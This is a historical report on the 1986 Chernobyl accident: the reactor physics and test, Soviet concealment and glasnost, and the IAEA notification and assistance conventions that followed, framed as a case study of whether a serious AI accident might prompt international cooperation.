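# International cooperation after Chernobyl, and what it suggests for an AI accident

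## What happened at Chernobyl, and who answered for reactor safety before it?

On 26 April 1986, one of the four reactors at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in northern Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union, exploded during a test. For about ten days the wreck released radioactive material, which the wind spread across Europe. No accident in civil nuclear power has been worse. Within five months, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that deals with civil nuclear energy, adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994.

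Some people who worry about advanced AI ask about Chernobyl because they expect a serious AI accident to frighten rival companies and governments into working together. Chernobyl is a good test of this idea because it caused real fear and states quickly began to cooperate. It is less clear how much those states gave up.

### The test and the explosion

The station stood about 130 km north of Kiev and 20 km from the border with Belarus. Its reactors were RBMKs. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, the Soviet Union used this design only in its own republics and exported another type.

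A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons, some of which split more atoms. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and water flows through tubes in the graphite to carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when more of the water boils, the chain reaction can speed up, which makes more heat and boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (the voids are the steam bubbles). Other effects kept it in check in normal running, but the IAEA's safety advisers concluded in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that they failed to do so on the night of the accident.

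The test was meant to make the plant safer. David Fischer explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that a reactor needs electricity for its pumps and instruments even while it is shutting down, and that if the outside supply fails, the diesel generators take a while to start. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam stopped could supply electricity until the generators started.

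The plan was to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. But the reactor had first spent about 11 hours at half power, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. When the operators reduced the power further, it collapsed to 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200. By then they had raised almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the reaction, too far to be of much use in an emergency. The operators changed the procedure on the spot and went ahead with the test.

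At about 1:23 in the morning the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight cooling pumps drew their power from the turbine, so they slowed down too. Less water reached the core, more of it boiled, and the reaction sped up. The emergency shutdown then made this worse, because each control rod carried a length of graphite below its absorbing section. As the rods came down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The IAEA's advisers thought this was "probably a decisive contributory factor", but added that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Soviet designers had known about this fault in the rods since 1983.

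According to Fischer, power peaked at roughly a hundred times the reactor's nominal level. The fuel burst, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne plate that covered the core, tearing open the tubes that were still intact. A second explosion, possibly of hydrogen, followed two or three seconds later, and the graphite caught fire.

Most Western power reactors stand inside a containment, a strong sealed building meant to hold in steam and radioactive material if the cooling system breaks. An RBMK had only what the IAEA's advisers called "localized" containment, with separate compartments around different parts of the plant. The compartment around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes. If more burst at once, the pressure would lift the lid and expose the burning core to the open air.

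### Fallout, evacuation and deaths

*Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, estimates that at least 5% of the reactor core escaped. Iodine-131 and caesium-137 did most of the harm to the public. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it is dangerous for weeks. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Caesium-137 takes thirty years to lose half its radioactivity and stays in the soil. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), gives the standard figures of about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of caesium-137 released. A petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays a second. Nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere had already released about eleven times as much caesium-137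 as the accident did.

The wind carried the radioactive material first west and north and later in every direction, and rain determined where it came down. In Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, an area of 150,000 square kilometres, home to more than five million people, counted as contaminated. Another 45,000 square kilometres elsewhere in Europe exceeded the same caesium threshold. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, reports fallout in more than twenty countries. Instruments could detect traces in nearly every country of the northern hemisphere.

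Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town, Pripyat, within the first few days. They moved 115,000 people in 1986 and resettled another 220,000 later. They did much less to stop people drinking contaminated milk. The radioactive iodine in the milk was dangerous for only a few weeks, so a warning that came a week late lost much of its value. Poland promptly handed out protective iodine, and many European governments took fresh milk off the market or changed how farmers fed their animals. UNSCEAR judged that these measures reduced thyroid doses in those countries to negligible levels. In the Soviet Union timely advice was lacking, particularly for private farmers, and children went on drinking contaminated milk.

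Two workers died at once or soon after. Another 134 people had radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within four months. By the mid-2000s, doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or adolescents at the time of the accident. Radiation caused a substantial share of these cancers, and 15 had been fatal by 2005. The WHO's *Chernobyl*, a release on a joint report by United Nations bodies, described damage to mental health as "the largest public health problem created by the accident" and attributed it partly to a lack of accurate information.

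Researchers have to calculate larger death tolls because no test can show whether radiation caused a particular cancer, and most doses were low. The six million people who stayed in the contaminated areas received about 9 millisieverts per person over twenty years, roughly the dose from one CT scan. Researchers start with the cancer risk observed in survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, who received much larger doses all at once. They then scale that risk down in proportion to the dose and multiply it by the number of people exposed.

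Estimates of the death toll depend first on whom they count. The best-known figure, up to 4,000 eventual deaths, appeared in a release that a journal reprinted as *UN report* (2006). It covers only the most exposed groups. *consequences for health*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, lists these as 200,000 emergency and recovery workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the worst-affected areas. Fischer reports that a 1996 conference covered 7.1 million residents and estimated 6,600 fatal cancers over 85 years. About 870,000 of the same people would die of cancer anyway. Laka (2011), a group critical of nuclear power, argues that the reports of the IAEA and the World Health Organization imply more than 9,000 deaths, and that many other studies estimate several times as many.

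The estimated death toll also depends on whether very small doses do any harm. Based on UNSCEAR's figures, the individual doses of the 98 million people in Belarus, Ukraine and the affected regions of Russia add up to about 125,000 sieverts. The 500 million people in the rest of Europe received an average of only 0.3 millisieverts each, an eighth of the yearly dose from natural sources, but their combined dose was slightly higher, at about 130,000 sieverts. If harm is strictly proportional to dose, including the rest of Europe roughly doubles the death toll. If doses below some threshold do no harm, most of those extra deaths disappear from the estimate. Cancer statistics can't show which is correct, because the increase would be too small to see. UNSCEAR therefore declined to give any total, citing "unacceptable uncertainties", but still accepted the proportional rule as a cautious basis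 for protecting people.

### The IAEA before 1986

Soviet designers, ministries and a regulator were responsible for the reactor. The IAEA's advisers judged that the regulator was neither independent nor strong enough to resist pressure for production. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had any authority over the plant's safety.

The founders of the IAEA had expected something somewhat different. The agency began work in 1957 with a mandate to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy. Its Statute also allowed it to write safety standards and to run safeguards, meaning accounts and inspections to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material to military use. Safeguards and safety standards started out on much the same footing, since the agency could apply either to projects it assisted, but to anything else only at the request of the states concerned. It also had to respect "the sovereign rights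 of States" in all its work.

Planners assumed that the agency would handle large amounts of nuclear material and assist many projects, and that binding safety standards would spread with this help. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and later worked for the agency, shows that little came of this. The Board of Governors, the smaller of the agency's two governing bodies, separated safeguards inspection from safety work in 1959 and 1960. It allowed up to two safety inspections a year at an assisted project, but the agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. In 1974 the Board decided that a new series of reactor safety codes would be recommendations. Two years later it replaced routine safety inspections with advisory visits, which a state could accept or decline. According to *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017), the agency's staff had wanted binding standards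 since the 1960s, but the Board never agreed to them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States led to more safety work but not to binding standards.

Safeguards, by contrast, became compulsory for many states under a separate agreement, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968. Article III requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Hibbs points out that this gave the agency a freedom of action in safeguards that it never had in safety. An inspector at a power station in such a country could check whether any fuel was missing, but had no authority to check whether the shutdown system worked. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not oblige it to accept even the check on fuel.

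Governments treated nuclear weapons and reactor safety differently because a state that secretly builds a bomb is plainly a danger to other states, whereas they thought of a badly run reactor as mainly a danger to the people who lived near it. Three IAEA lawyers, Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, compare nuclear safety with transport in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Binding international rules on the safety of ships and aircraft existed long before 1986. Ships and aircraft go to other countries, which then have their own reasons to care how the owner maintains them. A power station stays under the jurisdiction of one state, so the lawyers found it unsurprising that states had accepted few binding rules about its safety.

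The reasoning was flawed because what a reactor releases can cross borders. Residents of Copenhagen complained repeatedly about the Swedish reactor at Barsebäck, 20 km away across the water. But complaints about a plant that was running normally gave governments little reason to give up control over their own reactors.

### Procedural duties and restraint

This report distinguishes between two kinds of commitment that states make: procedural duties and restraint. A procedural duty requires a state to notify others, report to them or let them inspect its activities. After Chernobyl, for example, states accepted a duty to tell other countries about an accident whose radioactive material may reach them. A government can fully meet this duty and still run every reactor it has. Restraint means giving up or limiting something that a state would otherwise build, run or test. The clearest nuclear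 example is Article II of the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire any.

States usually give up more under duties of restraint than under procedural duties, but procedural duties matter too. The Soviet children who kept drinking contaminated milk needed information within days. Procedural duties can also support restraint. Inspections under the NPT limit nothing by themselves, but without them each state would have to trust its neighbours' promises about weapons. Binding safety standards are harder to classify as procedure or restraint. A rule that an operator can meet with better paperwork is close to procedure, while a rule that no reactor may run without full containment is closer to restraint, and would have closed every RBMK in the Soviet Union.

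Before 1986, states had made few international commitments on reactor accidents. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1963 to help one another after a radiation accident, and in 1984 and 1985 the agency issued voluntary guidelines on assistance and information sharing. When the reactor exploded, no general treaty required the Soviet Union to tell anyone.

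## What did the Soviet government hide, and how far did glasnost open it up?

For almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet government told the public nothing. At first its leaders knew little themselves, because officials at the plant and in the ministries sent them badly wrong reports. By the fourth day they knew how bad the accident was, and from then on they chose what to hold back. These two failures need different remedies, because a treaty can oblige a government to pass on bad news but can't help much if the government's own officials have kept the news from it.

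### From the explosion to Gorbachev's broadcast

The first reports went to Moscow on Saturday 26 April. In *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (1986), the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, described an explosion that had brought down the roof and upper walls of the reactor building, and a fire that was out by six in the morning. The Communist Party's Central Committee also received an *Urgent Report* (1986) from A. N. Makukhin, the first deputy minister of energy, who wrote that staff were taking measures to cool the reactor core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the town. In fact the explosion had destroyed the core. Somebody wrote the name of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, on one copy of this letter, translated elsewhere as *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986).

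The mistake began at the plant. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the National Security Archive's collection of documents from the Soviet leadership, Bryukhanov told Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of energy, that the reactor was undamaged. But Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist at the party newspaper Pravda, later wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation situation in Pripyat "was clear within an hour". He also complained that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. They therefore waited for instructions from leaders who thought the reactor was intact.

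Bryukhanov may have believed what he reported, since hardly anyone in the industry thought an RBMK could explode. The leaders learned more after a government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, reached the site that Saturday. On Sunday the authorities evacuated Pripyat in about three hours. Gorbachev later said in his defence, published by the Gorbachev Foundation, that even top experts did not at first realise how serious the situation was. The documents support that claim for Saturday, but less and less for the days that followed.

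The Politburo, the small committee of party leaders that ran the country, discussed the accident on Monday 28 April. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) translates the working record. Dolgikh said there were 1,000 roentgens near the reactor (a few hundred can kill) and 130 people with radiation poisoning. He thought the radioactive cloud had spread 60 km, but the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said it had reached Vilnius, several hundred kilometres away, the day before. The head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the population was calm but only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

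Gorbachev wanted to issue a statement quickly. Several others at the meeting agreed, and nobody argued for silence. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, a former foreign minister, asked for wording that would not cause panic, and suggested giving special information to the allied countries that bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first.

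That same morning, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast. The staff first looked for a leak in their own plant but found none, and other Nordic stations were also detecting radioactivity. The second volume of *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes Swedish papers on what happened next. The dust had travelled about 900 miles, and experts in Stockholm almost entirely worked out its cause. The CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden, so Dobrynin had overrated the Americans.

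In the evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a notice a few sentences long. According to the text published by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, TASS reported that one reactor had been damaged, the injured were receiving help and a government commission was at work. TASS did not mention radiation or the evacuation of Pripyat. It also claimed, according to the Macau Daily Times, that this was the first accident at a Soviet power station. That was false, because fuel had failed at Chernobyl itself in 1982. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Unsealed Soviet Archives Reveal Cover-ups at Chernobyl Plant Before Disaster* (2021), documents that Ukraine released that year show that the authorities covered up the resulting release of radiation.

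Sweden may not have forced the announcement. Nobody mentions Sweden in the surviving record of the Monday meeting, so the leaders may have agreed to publish before they heard about Forsmark. But in July Gorbachev asked his officials why the first news of the cloud had come from the Swedes. In any case, the leaders knew on Monday that they couldn't hide the accident from other countries. They had already evacuated a town of 45,000 people without announcing it. If the wind had kept the cloud over Soviet territory, they might well have stayed silent, as Soviet authorities had since 1957 about a nuclear waste explosion near Kyshtym in the Urals.

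By Tuesday 29 April, the leaders had been told how serious the accident was. One of them, Vitaly Vorotnikov, wrote in his diary that Dolgikh had called the situation "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed" (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, 1986). The Politburo set up an Operational Group under Ryzhkov to run the response. The record of the group's first session, the National Security Archive's *Protocol #1* (1986), lists the head of the KGB among its members.

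The leaders were also deciding how to present the accident. Cassidy (2026), in *Chernobyl at 40*, quotes Gorbachev telling a Politburo meeting to say that the plant was under renovation, so that the accident would not reflect badly on Soviet reactors. This was misleading but partly true, since the staff had been shutting the reactor down for scheduled repairs. Ryzhkov suggested three press releases: one for Soviet citizens, one for the allied states, and one for Western Europe and North America.

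On Wednesday the government admitted 197 injuries and announced that the chain reaction had stopped. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled*, noted that the government gave no figures for how much radioactive material had escaped or for the peak radiation around the plant. Other governments needed those figures to decide what to do about milk and vegetables.

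By then foreigners also doubted true statements from the Soviet government. It had put the number of deaths at two, which was correct for the first day. According to an American memorandum in the National Security Archive collection, "the entire intelligence community" found this figure preposterous.

In early May the Soviet government allowed Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, to visit and to fly over the plant by helicopter. It agreed to send the agency regular radiation readings and to explain the accident at a meeting in Vienna. Meanwhile, the G7 leaders had offered aid and asked for information about the cause.

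Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, eighteen days after it happened. In a television address, he spoke of nuclear energy that had "got out of control" and proposed an international system for nuclear safety, which the next section covers.

### Hospitals, exposure limits and food

The Operational Group kept secret minutes, known as protocols, which are the best evidence of what the leaders knew while officials were telling people that nothing threatened their health. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist from the Ukrainian city of Zhytomyr who joined the Soviet parliament, later published them. She quotes several in the National Security Archive collection.

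On 6 May the group heard that 3,454 people were in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness. On 8 May it recorded that the health ministry had raised the limit on the population's exposure tenfold, and could raise it to fifty times the old limit in special cases. On 12 May 10,198 people were in hospital, 345 of them with symptoms. Yaroshinskaya writes that hospitals began to discharge patients in large numbers soon after the limits were raised, and she concludes that the new limits explain this "miraculous" recovery.

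Her evidence of secrecy is strong, but her evidence about the hospital discharges is weaker. The number of people in hospital was still rising four days after the ministry raised the limits. Most of these patients had no symptoms of radiation sickness, and doctors may have admitted many only for examination. Later studies confirmed 134 cases of radiation sickness, fewer than the protocols had counted. A government can also have good reason to accept higher doses in an emergency, because moving people from their homes harms them too. But people who did not know the limits had changed could not judge for themselves whether to leave or whether to give their children local milk.

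The group's decisions about children are harder to defend. On 23 June it allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where they would receive no more than 10 rem in the first year. That maximum, 100 millisieverts, is twice the yearly limit that Savranskaya's collection gives for American radiation workers. A month earlier the head of the Soviet weather service, Yuri Israel, had warned that even the less contaminated areas needed strict control of food, especially milk.

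By August the meat industry had about 10,000 tonnes of contaminated meat in cold storage and expected another 30,000. A paper attached to one of the protocols recommended distributing it as widely as possible around the country, in sausages and tins that mixed one part contaminated meat with ten parts normal meat. Cassidy reports that the plan left out Moscow. Mixing the meat lowers each person's dose. But if harm is strictly proportional to dose, the total number of cancers stays the same and the risk is spread among more people, who did not know they were sharing it.

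Cassidy found a similar scheme in the files of the East German secret police, the Stasi. East German officials told the public that there was "absolutely no danger", but many people could watch West German television and stopped buying fresh produce. The Stasi then proposed to export more of it to West Germany. The West Germans began turning away vehicles that gave off too much radiation, so the Stasi made its junior staff wash the vehicles.

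Five years after the accident, a Soviet deputy prosecutor-general told Yaroshinskaya that the affected areas had produced 47,500 tonnes of meat and two million tonnes of milk over the contamination limits from 1986 to 1989. He thought this had put 75 million people in danger, which is hard to reconcile with the low average doses that UNSCEAR later calculated. His figures on iodine are more alarming. The zone with the most iodine-131 had 160,000 children under seven, and 17% of the children there had received more than 100 rem to the thyroid, compared with 2% of adults.

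The KGB monitored what people in Kiev were saying about the accident. In one report, an officer described rumours among foreign students, some of whom thought it was political revenge or a punishment for Communists. He told his informers to find out who was spreading panic.

### What the Politburo heard on 3 July

Shcherbina gave the Politburo his commission's findings on 3 July. The fullest English version is the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Shcherbina called the operators' mistakes the key cause of the accident, but said flaws in the reactor had turned them into a disaster. The void effect, by which boiling speeds up the chain reaction, was twice as strong in practice as the designers had projected. The control rods could strengthen it further when they began entering the core. RBMKs were "potentially dangerous", and his experts expected an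 international inspection to leave the reactor "ostracized".

He also told the leaders that Soviet nuclear plants had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns during the previous five-year plan, 104 of them at Chernobyl. The energy ministry's governing board had not discussed safety once since 1983.

The meeting turned into a quarrel between ministries. Efim Slavsky blamed a "completely senseless experiment". He ran the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive body that made nuclear weapons and had developed the RBMK. His deputy, Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev took his own notes, translated as *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986). In them, Shasharin, an energy official, admits he knew before the accident that the reactor was unreliable, but adds that "you will not find it in the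 papers". A representative of the nuclear regulator told the meeting that the void effect was already known when officials approved the design.

The secrecy that kept information from foreigners had also kept it from operators and leaders. Bryukhanov told the Politburo that he had not known about a similar accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975. The party leader of Belarus, which received much of the fallout, said his republic had not got the early information that went to the Ukrainian government. Dolgikh complained of the "super-secretiveness" of Slavsky's ministry. The leaders had received some warning, however. The Wilson Center's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a February 1979 KGB report to the Central Committee on faults in the plant's construction.

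Foreign scientists had already published models of the accident. "So what should we do now", asked the energy minister, Anatoly Majorets, "present lies to the IAEA?" Gorbachev wanted to give other countries as much information as possible, except on military matters. He said openness would be a victory and secrets would only hurt the Soviet Union, particularly since the West already knew the facts. He also told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the session itself.

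Five days later the KGB had a list of 26 kinds of information about the accident to keep secret or restrict to official use. The Wilson Center has published it as *Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident* (1986). The first item is information "revealing the true causes of the accident". Others cover the amount and composition of the material released, contaminated food, the doses people had received, and rates of sickness. The health ministry had already ordered tighter secrecy on 27 June. The list does not prove that Gorbachev approved it, but the KGB still treated the cause of the accident as secret after his call for openness. The Politburo's public statement later in July was in line with what the KGB wanted. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the statement under the headline *'Gross breaches' caused accident* (1986).

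### The account in Vienna

From 25 to 29 August 1986, Soviet scientists explained the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. Valery Legasov, a chemist at the Kurchatov Institute, the main Soviet centre for nuclear research, led the delegation. The IAEA's safety advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), based their first report, INSAG-1, on this meeting. The 1992 report that earlier pages have drawn on, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), is a revision of INSAG-1.

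The delegation openly described the void effect and supplied data on control rod positions, the power level and the distribution of power through the core. Some of this was probably covered by the KGB's list. But the delegation attributed the accident to an unlikely series of violations by the operators, and did not mention that the emergency shutdown system could speed up the reaction.

The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and, as they later admitted, "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". They had little time, and warned in INSAG-1 that some details would probably turn out to be wrong, as several did.

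| View in 1986 (INSAG-1) | View in 1992 (INSAG-7) |
|---|---|
| Safety rules forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of heat. | No such rule existed, though there should have been one. |
| Operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer could permit this and had done so. It did not affect the accident. |
| An operator's error made the power collapse to 30 megawatts. | The cause is unknown. The control system may have failed. |
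| Operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor. |
| Operators left too few control rods in the core. | This is true, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had realised. The operators probably did not know how few were left. |

Some of the errors in the left-hand column were honest mistakes. Shcherbina had also told the Politburo that the rules categorically forbade switching off the emergency cooling, so the delegation was repeating what the commission believed. The claim about the 700-megawatt rule looks more suspicious. In July Shcherbina had described the rule as "now" in force, apparently because officials had introduced it after the accident, but in Vienna Soviet experts told the advisers that it was part of normal procedure. They may have confused the old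 rules with the new ones, but their claim made the dead operators look guiltier.

The omission of the control rods is the clearest case of concealment. Legasov had answered Gorbachev's questions at the July session, and Shcherbina's report to that session had named the rods as a serious defect. The KGB had since put the true causes at the top of its list. A frank account would also have been expensive. The regulator's representative had told the Politburo that 40% of Soviet nuclear plants used reactors of this type.

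The Soviet government benefited from being partly candid. In October, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Chernobyl had stopped being an active part of anti-Soviet propaganda after the Vienna meeting.

### How outsiders found the fault in the rods

The designers hung graphite below most of the control rods to keep water out of the space that a raised rod left behind. This gave each rod a greater effect on the reaction, because lowering it replaced graphite, which absorbs very few neutrons, with a strong absorber.

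But the graphite was shorter than the core, which was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so at an even speed the graphite would have taken about three seconds to do this. Engineers call an emergency shutdown a "scram", and the resulting boost to the reaction a "positive scram".

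The effect matters little if enough rods are already partway down, but on the night of the accident too few were. The core was also so large that its top and bottom behaved almost like two separate reactors, so absorbers entering at the top did little to limit the surge at the bottom.

Soviet engineers understood this well enough to deal with it before the Vienna meeting. On 3 July, Shcherbina listed urgent measures that included keeping at least 30 rods permanently lowered to a depth of 1.2 metres in the core. That is almost exactly the depth of the water below the graphite. A rod that starts from there has already pushed the water out, so lowering it further can hardly speed up the reaction.

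Foreign scientists worked out the fault from data the delegation gave them. Late in 1986, some of them tried to reproduce the accident on computers. The power distribution reported in Vienna implied a weaker void effect than they had assumed, which made it hard to match the speed of the surge. They looked for something else that could have added to the surge, and some Western analysts proposed the positive scram. Soviet experts first acknowledged the fault at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

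The full history took longer to come out. A Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg reported that staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design organisation had written to the other RBMK plants that it would limit how far operators could raise the rods, but it never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". In INSAG-7, the IAEA's advisers called this reprehensible and wrote that their first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the fault in 1986.

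INSAG-7 put more weight on the design, but it still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, thought the report was still too hard on them. In Nuclear Engineering International, he responded to the criticism that the cooling water had entered the core almost at boiling point. He argued that operators of an RBMK could not avoid this, and that if a reactor can explode under conditions nobody can avoid, the only answer is to forbid its use. Dyatlov had an obvious personal interest, since a Soviet court had sent him to prison. His argument is a fair one against blaming the staff for that condition, but it does not excuse going ahead with the test at less than a third of the planned power.

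### Glasnost after 1986

Glasnost, usually translated as "openness", was Gorbachev's policy of allowing more criticism and public discussion. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* (Hushtyn, 2021) dates the announcement of the policy to February 1986, two months before the accident, but the Soviet government was slow to apply it to Chernobyl.

At first, complaints went through the Communist Party. About 600,000 people, known as liquidators, worked on the clean-up between 1986 and 1990. In October 1986 a group of them wrote to Pravda from a sanatorium. They had no winter clothes, no doctors who knew about radiation sickness, and none of the money and housing that officials had promised them. The editor passed the letter to the Politburo, and the Central Committee condemned the "unacceptably heartless" way officials had treated them. The response was fairly sympathetic,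 but the party still decided which complaints to hear.

Censorship lasted well beyond the first emergency. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev about *The Chernobyl Notebook*, an account by the nuclear engineer G. U. Medvedev that officials were keeping out of print. In Savranskaya's summary of the letter, Sakharov thought it illogical that foreigners should know more about the disaster than Soviet citizens. He told Gorbachev that he would make the work widely known abroad. The literary journal Novy Mir published the account in 1989.

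Soviet newspapers did not publish detailed maps of the contamination until 1989, though the authorities had held such data for years. The weather service had mapped radiation across Ukraine, Belarus and Russia on 1 July 1987. The delay mattered because people were still farming contaminated land. In 1989 the government also admitted the Kyshtym explosion, 32 years after it happened.

By this time people were protesting in several republics. In September 1988 thousands of Lithuanians formed a human ring around the Ignalina plant, which used RBMKs larger than those at Chernobyl. An Associated Press photograph reproduced in Particle News' *Chernobyl at 40 files expose Soviet bloc disinformation on disaster* (2026) shows demonstrators in Ukraine on the third anniversary of the accident, holding signs that read "Down with the Chernobyl mysteries!" Belarusians marched in Minsk. The national movements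 in these republics sincerely cared about Chernobyl, but the cause was also useful to them. Central ministries had built the reactors and officials in Moscow had withheld the facts, so a demand for information about radiation easily became a demand for control over the republic's own affairs.

The party still blocked some attempts to organise. In 1989 a group of Ukrainian liquidators led by Grigory Lepin tried to found an association covering the whole Soviet Union. They wanted to help with welfare and to check how officials were spending the clean-up money. Local party officials objected most to the checks on spending. The party committee of Slavutich, the town built to replace Pripyat, called the association "inexpedient", and the founding conference never took place.

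In 1986 the leaders had discussed which version of events to give each audience, but by 1989 they were losing control of the press. In January Gorbachev told the Politburo that "demagogues" were inflaming the debate on nuclear power, and that knowledge was the only weapon against rumours. In November his colleagues complained that almost no newspaper except Pravda would print medical specialists, while writers they considered incompetent appeared often. Ryzhkov was annoyed that Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's advisers on Chernobyl, had gone to Minsk and joined the demonstrations.

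The Operational Group's protocols stayed secret until the Soviet state was collapsing. After the failed coup of August 1991, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, banned the Communist Party, and members of parliament received the papers. In December Yaroshinskaya saw workers loading the parliament's archives into cars and decided to copy the protocols before they disappeared. One official refused to let her use the parliament's copying centre, and another told her to get permission from the organisation that had classified them, the now-banned Communist Party. She made the copies at the offices of the newspaper Izvestia instead. Fearing that the Communists might return, she kept one original and put a copy back in the safe. She published the protocols in 1992.

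Russia still keeps almost all the working records of Politburo sessions secret, and Cassidy turned to the Stasi files partly because so few people can see the KGB's files in Moscow. Ukraine has been more open, and presented another set of once-secret papers before the fortieth anniversary, as UNN reported in *Declassified Chernobyl archives released ahead of 40th anniversary* (2026).

Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl, "more than anything else, opened the possibility of much greater freedom of expression", but the timing counts against this. He had announced glasnost before the explosion. If the accident had been the main cause, nuclear matters would probably have been among the first to open up. Instead, censors were still holding back Medvedev's book and the contamination maps in 1987 and 1988, when Soviet readers were already reading about Stalin's crimes.

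Gorbachev's claim is more convincing as an account of what he learned from the accident, which was that ministries could keep a general secretary ignorant. In June 1986 he warned soldiers and scientists not to use secrecy to hide the state of the nuclear industry from the Politburo. Savranskaya sees the influence of glasnost in the July session, where officials contradicted one another and questioned the party leadership. But Gorbachev could want more candour from his ministries without wanting the public to hear it all. Soviet citizens learned most of what the Politburo had known only after scientists, journalists and protesters pressed for it, and they got the protocols only when the party could no longer withhold them.

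## What do the two 1986 conventions oblige states to do?

After Chernobyl, governments negotiated two treaties on what states should do after the next nuclear accident, and the members of the IAEA adopted both on 26 September 1986. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to warn others if radioactive material from an accident may reach them. The Assistance Convention sets out how states request and give help in a nuclear emergency. Both treaties contain only procedural duties, some of them weaker than they appear, and neither limits the reactors that a state may build or run.

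### Drafts from before the accident

The IAEA began discussing emergency help in 1958. These discussions led to the Nordic agreement of 1963, but not to a treaty open to all members. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's collection on nuclear law after Chernobyl, the IAEA had a draft of such a treaty in the mid-1960s but gave it up as unattainable.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island revived the idea. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly proposed that governments prepare a convention on nuclear safety cooperation and emergency help. The IAEA expected such a treaty to take a long time, so it first wrote its voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985, which negotiators might later use for a treaty.

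After Chernobyl, states moved much faster. In early May 1986 the G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and Australia pressed for agreements on both notification and assistance. On 14 May Gorbachev proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy in his television address. A week later the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to bring government experts together. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report on the talks, lists experts from 62 states, who met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus. A special session of the General Conference, where every member of the agency has a seat, adopted them six weeks later.

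In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's collection, Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear law, says the two conventions took about one month to produce, while three IAEA lawyers say four. Both figures are reasonable, since the expert meeting lasted just under four weeks and a little over four months passed between the Board's decision and the adoption of the treaties.

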